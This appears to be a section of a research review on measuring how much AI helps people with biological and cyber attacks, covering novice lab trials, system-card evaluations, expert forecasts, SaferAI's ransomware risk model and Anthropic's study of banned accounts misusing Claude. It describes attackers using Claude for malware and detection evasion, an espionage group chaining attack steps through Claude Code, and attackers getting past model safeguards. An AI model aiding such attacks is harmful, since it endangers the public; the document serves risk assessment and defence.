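Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 could program, and most did a single longer task either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95%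 interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. A ratio can also make low scores sound high. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts average accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers would still have been wrong. (Those averages give a ratio of 3.4, so the post and the paper probably averaged differently.) But the questions were hard, and experts average only about 22% on one of the tests, on virology.

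Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the models' best performance. Even for written work, a model's own score was a poor predictor of how well a novice would do with it. Safeguards did not explain the shortfall, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could also serve harmful purposes.

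### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

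Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials to use. The five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

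| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The first row shows the main measure, which the team had chosen in advance. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a risk ratio of 0.79. The rate was about a fifth lower with AI, but only nine people completed the core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead.

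The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, these limits correspond to success rates of 1.6% and 17% for novices with AI. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI made novices much less successful, or that it more than doubled their success rate.

The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved far harder. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore rests on a small number of successes, and people who cite the trial as proof that AI doesn't help are reading too much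 into it.

The data are more informative about how often novices with AI succeed. The 4 successes among the 77 novices with AI are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, well below the 40% the team had planned for. That limits how capable mid-2025 models could make a typical novice in eight weeks. It is less reassuring about the most able novices, because five people completed the core tasks without AI.

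### Signs of smaller gains

The AI group tended to do better on individual tasks and steps. More people in that group kept their cells alive, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended regularly. The second comparison is weaker because random assignment no longer guarantees similar groups once some people have dropped out.

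Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants must complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones. One participant who starts well can therefore raise the group's completion rate on several steps.

In an analysis it had not planned in advance, the team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, interprets the overall results as giving some confidence that there was no large effect, together with signs of a modest one. That seems right for the single tasks, but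 there is too little data on the whole sequence to exclude a large effect.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States points the same way but is too small to add much evidence. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet group had succeeded. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

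Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance and record where people fail and why. Those records would help a developer decide which answers to block, but a forecaster still needs success rates, which require more participants.

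### Was hands-on skill the bottleneck?

A common explanation for the weak laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and can't easily write down. A task list captures the written steps of an experiment, such as choosing a method, and AI does well on those, but keeping the cells alive depends on manual skill and observation.

Professional scientists also seem to use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In the 2025 trial, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells. The Los Alamos team abandoned an early version of its pilot that used spoken and video help, partly because the model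 kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

However, the results by task don't fit this explanation well. Keeping cells alive depends heavily on practical skill, yet AI seemed to help most with that task, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it, which the team had not expected. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was completing the DNA assembly, a task that begins with analysis at a computer.

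Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to find out what went wrong in that task. Only 29 people in the AI group made their last attempt with a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original count had put the success rate at 12 out of 56 (21%), which made hands-on skill look like the problem. That count included everyone who had requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those.

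Wrong advice from the models on a step that needs no laboratory skill therefore explains part of the poor result. If everyone in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful than the rest, and those who chose badly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

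This changes the parallel with exposure scores, because novices using AI had trouble with written steps as well as practical ones. Models that beat experts on written tests gave novices bad advice on a written step. One reason for the gap is that experts wrote the test questions and knew what information to include. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse on poorly worded questions. An expert might also have noticed a wrong answer. Anyone rating the steps of an attack should therefore consider whether the particular attacker could get each step right with AI, which can't be determined by testing the model alone.

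Biologists disagree about how much inexperience prevents people from doing dangerous biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, counts tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for people without training. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to biological harm needs only foundational laboratory skills. The cell results favour their view of basic skills, but the low completion rate for the whole sequence shows that most novices can fail a series of individually manageable tasks.

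### Plans by trained biologists

Trained biologists could also misuse biology, and they may be more likely to succeed than novices. AI developers have run trials with them, but the participants only produce a written plan. The developers publish the results in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model.

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the attempt.

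| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures. A procedure with four critical failures still doesn't work, so the drop from 6.6 to 4.3 can look like more progress than it is. A procedure would become usable only with no critical failures, or with few enough for the user to find and correct. The small groups also make the trend hard to judge. The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with Opus 4.5, an older model, though the two groups worked under slightly different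 conditions.

The model alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic adds that there would still be a significant gap between having a perfect written procedure and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists judged how much Mythos Preview would help someone cause a catastrophe. They typically rated it 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Several thought it helps most where the user knows least, but one warned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field. The wrong choices in the laboratory trial lend that warning some support. Specialists could generally produce largely feasible plans, but ten biologists from outside the field, working with the model, produced none that graders considered both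 heavily assisted by AI and likely to succeed.

The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a newer trial. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the model cut the time by roughly 87%. An exposure rater would give this work the top label, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

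Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of exercise would warn of a model that makes such plans workable before it arrives. It could do so only if feasibility scores rose gradually beforehand, and success rates on hacking ranges did not always rise gradually.

### Newer models and better-trained users

The 2025 trial tested models that are now old. It ended in August, and its results came out the following February. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. If so, the same trial with current models would probably find more uplift, at least in the DNA assembly task. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial, or one that measures how much AI helps trained biologists with lab work.

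Recent tests of models alone give mixed evidence about what such a trial would find. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used real laboratory records to test whether AI agents can decide which experiment to run next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint but a novice usually could not, which is a reason to expect AI to help people with some training more than novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a similar test in November 2026, warns that older tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

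Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known biological or chemical weapons, according to MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the company's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. In its June system card, Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Both judgements are cautious and based on written work and expert opinion, and no one has measured the effect in a laboratory. MCNAIR asks the company to run larger tests with people.

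Other features of the 2025 trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, and the organisers had simplified some tasks. This probably raised the success rate in both groups, so a real novice would do worse than 5% or 7%. It's harder to know how it affected the ratio between the two rates, because AI might help a great deal with planning a laboratory but hardly at all with getting past a supplier's checks.

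Some of the trial's rules made success harder by prohibiting participants from working longer than 156 hours, studying in the evenings or asking a more experienced friend, all of which an attacker could do. The AI group had got further through most tasks when the trial stopped, so extra time might have widened its lead. More practice with AI might also help, although participants who used it more heavily were not measurably better at keeping cells alive.

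Laboratory robots could remove some of the need for practical skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a model that ran experiments through a commercial robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. People still built that laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. Few attackers could afford that complementary investment. An attacker who used someone else's robots would avoid it, but would have to get the order past the owner.

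## Expert forecasts and risk models built from attack steps

A trial measures how much an existing model helps people. Estimating how much later models will help, or the harm that might follow, requires a forecast, and the most direct way to get one is to ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has run two such surveys on biology. The outcome of one question in each survey is now known.

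### When a model would match expert virologists

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The respondents then considered 13 possible advances in AI. The median expert estimate rose to 1.5% assuming that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

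The median respondent expected a model to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. The experts were well qualified, as 78% had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

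The experts also expected the later steps of an attack to matter a lot. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### How many novices would succeed with AI

For the second survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices in the 2025 laboratory trial would complete all three core tasks. The 77 people made their predictions before the results came in, and 30 of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts.

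| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate despite their knowing the work best, although the groups were too small to establish that ranking firmly.

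The virologists' error came mostly from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI, rather than how much AI would help. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual rate. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. The trial's confidence interval for this increase includes both figures. But the forecasts for novices with AI were clearly too high, because every group's median was above 13%, roughly the highest true rate that fits the data.

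After learning the results, 65 of the respondents answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Respondents also considered a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%. They therefore thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome.

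These answers also give reason to doubt the 1.5% from the first survey. The advance that was supposed to raise the risk to that level had already happened with o3 by the time of the second survey, yet the median was still 0.3%. The two groups of respondents differed, and some people in the second may not have known about o3. But people may also react less to an advance that has happened than they predicted when it was hypothetical.

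### Late on test scores, early on practical effects?

The two errors suggest that experts tend to expect AI to pass tests later than it does and to help people in practice sooner than it does. If so, forecasters could correct for this by moving the predicted dates for passing tests earlier and those for practical help later.

Two cases are weak support for such a rule, because two errors would point in opposite directions half the time if each were equally likely to go either way. Respondents to the first survey also forecast a date, which can be late, whereas those in the second forecast a success rate with the models of mid-2025, so 27% was "early" only if novices reach that rate with some later model. The second survey also took place after o3's result, which may have led some respondents to expect too much.

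The first half of the pattern also appears in AISI's trend lines for hacking, which predicted a later date for the capability than the actual one, although they were extrapolations and not expert judgements. The evidence for the second half comes mostly from one trial with nine successes in total.

A repeat of the trial would be the best test, and the respondents have already forecast its results. Their median forecast for novices with AI is a 7% success rate if the trial is repeated in 2026 and 11% if it is repeated in 2030. They now expect less from 2030 models than they had expected from 2025 models. That may be an overcorrection, since 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lie between 6% and 7.5%. A trial of the same size could not check a range that narrow, because one more success among 77 people would change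 the rate by 1.3 points.

Nobody can check the forecasts of an epidemic in this way. A 2028 without such an epidemic would be almost as likely if the annual risk were 1.5% as if it were 0.3%. It would take about 190 years without one for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. To learn from their mistakes, forecasters need to break the risk into parts they can observe more often.

### From attack steps to annual damage

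In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, proposed a way to do this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by choosing a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They split it into parts and estimate each part for a world without useful AI. Then they choose tests of AI ability, ask experts how each part would change with a model that reaches a given score, and combine the answers. For misuse, the calculation is

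annual harm = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the damage per success. As in any attack chain, P is the product of the chances of completing each step.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of hacking, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. Its steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics". The paper keeps a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

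In the example published in full, criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in a public website or device, copy each firm's data, encrypt its files and demand payment.

To estimate N, the team started with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. It assumed that 200 of these are groups of about ten people, that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through such a flaw. This leaves about nine groups, which the team rounded to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. It set A at 200 attempts a year. Without AI, the chances of success are as follows.

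| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the important systems and data | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect the data | 90% |
| Keep control of the malicious software | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt files and disrupt the business | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Recovery costs $650,000, and ransom adds an average of $165,000, since about 30% of victims pay a ransom of about $550,000. The annual harm is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

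Murray and colleagues checked this against the total that victims are known to have paid. If everyone in the trade earned as much as the members of these ten groups, ransoms would come to about $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. That is a fair match for a rough estimate, but the check tests only the product of the estimate's parts, so errors in two parts could cancel out.

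Some of the parts also depend on each other. One of the three estimates behind the 200 attempts divided 35 successful attacks per group per year by an assumed success rate of 10%, which gave 350 attempts. With the model's own rate of 6.4%, the estimate would have been about 550.

### Adding AI, with human and simulated experts

To include AI in the calculation, Murray and colleagues had to link a model's abilities to each part of it. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each part of the calculation, the team showed experts about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve that task but none harder, then estimated the part's value if criminals had that model.

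This takes a lot of expert time. The ransomware example alone required 50 estimates from each person, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them and then revised them.

For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it the same questions in each of five roles, such as a network defence specialist and a malware analyst. One human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values.

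The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware example to compare them with the nine people. For chances of success, the two sets of estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones, even though most of the individual estimates were close.

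The simulated experts' estimates changed modestly at each step. With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely estimate of the chance of getting into the network rose from 60% to 66%, and with a model that solves every task in both benchmarks it rose to 77%. In the same two cases, the estimated number of groups rose from 10 to 12 and then 18, and attempts per group rose from 200 to about 215 and then 250.

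The team combined all the estimates by drawing random values from the experts' ranges 100,000 times. For the AI of October 2025, 90% of the totals lay between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. For the stronger model, they lay between $30 million and $2.9 billion. The most likely total was roughly twice as high for the stronger model, but the top of each range is about 100 to 200 times the bottom.

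Across the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven and lowered it in two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts explained that unreliable tools could mislead skilled attackers. Part of the fall, however, comes from the way they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the model calculates an average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

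If the number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. A simulated expert who also thinks 10 is most likely but gives a range of 5 to 15 brings the average down to 10. The estimated risk then falls by about a quarter, although the expert has not predicted any change. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

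### Comparison with exposure scores

Exposure scores and risk models both start from a list of tasks and a judgement about how AI affects each one, but they differ in almost every later step.

| | Exposure score (Eloundou and colleagues) | Risk model (Murray and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | Ready-made, from O*NET | Chosen for each scenario from a catalogue of attack tactics |
| Rater | People who know language models, or GPT-4 | Nine security experts for one scenario, a language model for the rest |
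| Question | Would AI halve the time, at equal quality? | How likely is success with a model that can solve this test task? |
| Aggregation | Weighted average of the tasks | Product of the steps, then of attackers, attempts and damage |
| Baseline | A worker with today's usual software | Attackers without useful AI, estimated from past incidents |
| Date | None | None, but each estimate belongs to a benchmark score |

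How the steps are combined makes the largest difference. The nine steps of the ransomware attack have an average chance of success of 75%, but multiplying their probabilities gives the whole attack a 6.4% chance. This calculation also shows where help from AI would matter most. Raising the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75% would increase the attack's chance of success to 9.6%, whereas perfect data collection would increase it only to 7.1%.

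Risk models have an advantage for forecasting, shown in the last row of the table. If a forecaster can estimate when an AI model will reach a given benchmark score, the risk model converts that date into an estimate of harm. However, the risk model assumes that every attacker in the scenario has full access to the AI and uses it as soon as it is capable. This leaves out the diffusion lag between capability and use, which caused most of the problems in labour forecasts. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past an AI model's safeguards, but they left it out because determined attackers can currently do so.

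Exposure ratings could still supply one input to a risk model, the time AI saves on each step. The team based its main estimate of A, the number of attempts a year, on working time. It assumed that an average attempt takes a group about five person-days, that six members work on attacks, and that poor coordination halves their output, which gives about 150 attempts. A rating that AI would halve the time for every step would therefore imply 300. The simulated experts expected a much smaller rise, partly because other bottlenecks limit the number of attacks. More attacks draw more police attention and require more servers.

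*A framework for evaluating emerging cyberattack capabilities of AI* (2025), which Murray and colleagues describe, comes closer to an exposure rating. It draws on more than 12,000 real incidents and uses experts to identify bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. It then measures how much AI reduces the resources each bottleneck requires. An exposure score gives credit for speeding up trivial steps whenever a job has many small tasks, and this method avoids that. But it is of little use for steps that an attacker could not complete with any amount of resources, so a model based on chances of success suits novices better.

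Labour forecasts cannot borrow from these risk models in return. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method applies to diffuse risks such as labour-market disruption, where no single chain of events ends in harm.

### Objections to the risk models

Several of the benchmarks have little to do with the step they are supposed to inform. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, reasoning that some of its puzzles involve cryptography and that strong encryption might help the criminals negotiate. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this step. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues conclude that benchmarks show whether a capability exists but are not enough to estimate how likely or harmful its use would be.

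The SaferAI team replies that benchmarks are cheap, repeatable and available for every new model, while trials with people soon go out of date. Its experts were also free to infer broader abilities from a test task. This is a reasonable defence of using benchmarks, but it means the risk estimates depend mostly on the experts' inferences. The virology survey showed how unreliable such inferences can be, since respondents linked a test score to a large increase in risk that later respondents did not report.

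The highest level in the risk model is an AI that solves every benchmark task, so an AI well beyond that level gets the same risk estimate. The "current" estimates date from October 2025, before AI models had completed any of AISI's simulated networks, so the column for the strongest AI is probably the better guide to today's models.

There were only nine experts, and they did not all treat the task in the same way. One gave a third of the baseline value for a part that AI was supposed to improve. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues respond that a structured procedure limits such errors, and that simulated experts could eventually supply many more estimates. Simulated experts agree with each other more than people do, but the five used here are roles played by one language model, so they probably share its mistakes, just as panels of models share mistakes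 when they rate exposure.

The team tested its human review by falsifying three of a risk model's twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the model to a security expert. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that a reviewer notices planted errors, but weaker evidence that the other nine values are correct, because the expert might accept a plausible figure that is wrong.

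Another objection, from Jackson and colleagues, is that most risk models treat their parts as independent, which is rarely justified. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, for example, more criminals may take them up, so P and N would rise together. Estimating such links is laborious, because a model with five parts has ten pairs and one with ten parts has 45. The SaferAI models also hold defences fixed, which Murray and colleagues justify by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be right for a year or two, but if defenders caught up, holding defences fixed would make a longer forecast too high.

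The most serious problem is that forecasters have almost no record to check the models against. Criminals do not publish their failed attempts, and many victims keep quiet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of formula to compare companies' safety thresholds, cites an estimate of $500 billion a year for global damage from cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Jackson and colleagues add that the baseline is disappearing, because attacks in which AI played no part will become harder to find.

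Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers at least let people see where they disagree. They also say that if a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, the error will be obvious. That is true for an effect that large, but a doubling caused by AI could easily go unnoticed among the usual swings. According to surveys the team cites, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions at present and offers them for comparing scenarios. Even that use requires care, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges were enough to change the direction of some results.

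Biology has even less data. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a threshold for biological risk with the same approach but found insufficient evidence to set a numerical one.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Another proposal would replace the experts' judgement with a statistical relationship. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio, U, which is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. They suggest running trials with several models, recording each model's benchmark scores, and fitting an equation of the form

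U ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

where each β measures how much uplift changes with that score. Developers could then estimate the uplift of a new model within days and save trials for spot checks, or for models whose predicted uplift passes a set limit.

Since nobody can ethically run trials of real attacks, the trials would have to use safe tasks that resemble them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks along several dimensions and measuring their similarity. A safe task would qualify as a stand-in only if performance on it explained more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. Using exposure methods for dangerous work assumes that results on harmless tasks carry over to harmful ones. The proposal would test this assumption only partly, because researchers could check the relationship only on other harmless tasks and would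 have to assume that it still holds for the dangerous one.

If nobody succeeds without AI, which may be the most dangerous case, the ratio U is undefined because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, however, zero successes might only mean that success without AI is rare.

They also recommend that trials be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold gain. The 2025 laboratory trial rules out a fivefold gain for the tasks and models it tested, but a smaller gain might still matter a great deal if many people were willing to try.

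For now there are too few trials to fit the equation. An equation with three benchmarks has three coefficients, which can usually be set to match any three trials exactly, so only a fourth trial could reveal an error. Each kind of task would probably also need its own equation, because AI helped novices far more on the computer-based biology tasks that Zhang and colleagues set than it appeared to in the laboratory.

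## Records of misuse and of AI security incidents

To correct their estimates, forecasters need to know what attackers do with AI, but most attackers try to keep that secret. AI companies see part of it, because many attackers send their requests to models that the companies run. Researchers see another part on the forums where criminals trade advice. These records give some idea of how soon attackers use a new AI capability, but each leaves out many attackers.

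### Sorting misuse into attack techniques

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done with Claude and matched the summaries to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' actions that SaferAI used for its risk models. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 ATT&CK tactics. The method is much like observed exposure, but uses attack techniques instead of O\*NET tasks.

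| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84% |
| Writing malicious software | 67% |
| Collecting data from compromised machines | 56% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use AI to prepare attacks, and use it much less once they are inside a network. Over the year, their use of AI shifted slightly towards the later stages of an attack. For example, searching for valid accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common.

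The 6.5% does not show that AI is bad at moving through networks, because many attackers never get that far. In SaferAI's ransomware example, only about 18% of attempts get as far as spreading to other machines. Anthropic may also have banned some people before they reached that stage, and others may have had tools that worked well enough without AI. A better measure would be the share of attackers at that stage who used AI, but Anthropic cannot see the attackers who didn't use it.

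The 56% has the opposite problem, because some of these people may only have asked for a program that would collect data and never run it. A text-based classifier can easily confuse writing a tool with using it, and the difference matters a great deal for establishing when harm occurred.

### Why counting techniques misses the danger

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the attacker's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. They add these parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and the company wants to notice such people early. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

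The number of techniques an attacker used had a correlation of only 0.27 with this score, so it accounts for about 7% (0.27²) of the variation in risk. The number also varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

Guru and colleagues single out only one attacker with the maximum score of 100, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used and fewer than several low-risk attackers did. It differed from them by having AI link the steps. It built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that the model could carry out a step, examine the result and decide what to do next. ATT&CK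 has no entry for linking steps, so a list of the group's techniques looked ordinary.

The main lesson for applying task exposure to attacks is that a task list can omit the activity that matters most once AI can do it. Professionals built ATT&CK from years of real incidents, but it had no entry for linking the steps of an attack, because people had always done that themselves and nobody needed to list it separately. Anthropic is now discussing additions with MITRE. A new entry would record the activity from then on, but a score that counted it as one technique among 30 would still give it too little weight.

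Some of the study's other results depend on how Anthropic designed the score. People who used AI to move through a network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, but part of this difference comes from the high weight the score gives such activities. To check for another possible source of circularity, Guru and colleagues removed the attacker's technical skill from the score, and the ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed.

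The choice of accounts probably also weakened the correlation. The study included only accounts that Anthropic had banned and that had enough detail to classify. This excluded people who asked one suspicious question and left, who would have had few techniques and low scores. Including them would probably raise the correlation above 0.27, but it would not explain why the espionage group looked so ordinary.

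The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic presents this as a sign that attackers are becoming more dangerous, but concedes that better detection may explain part of it. The sample cannot be used to estimate how many attackers use AI in total, because it includes only some of the customers that one company caught.

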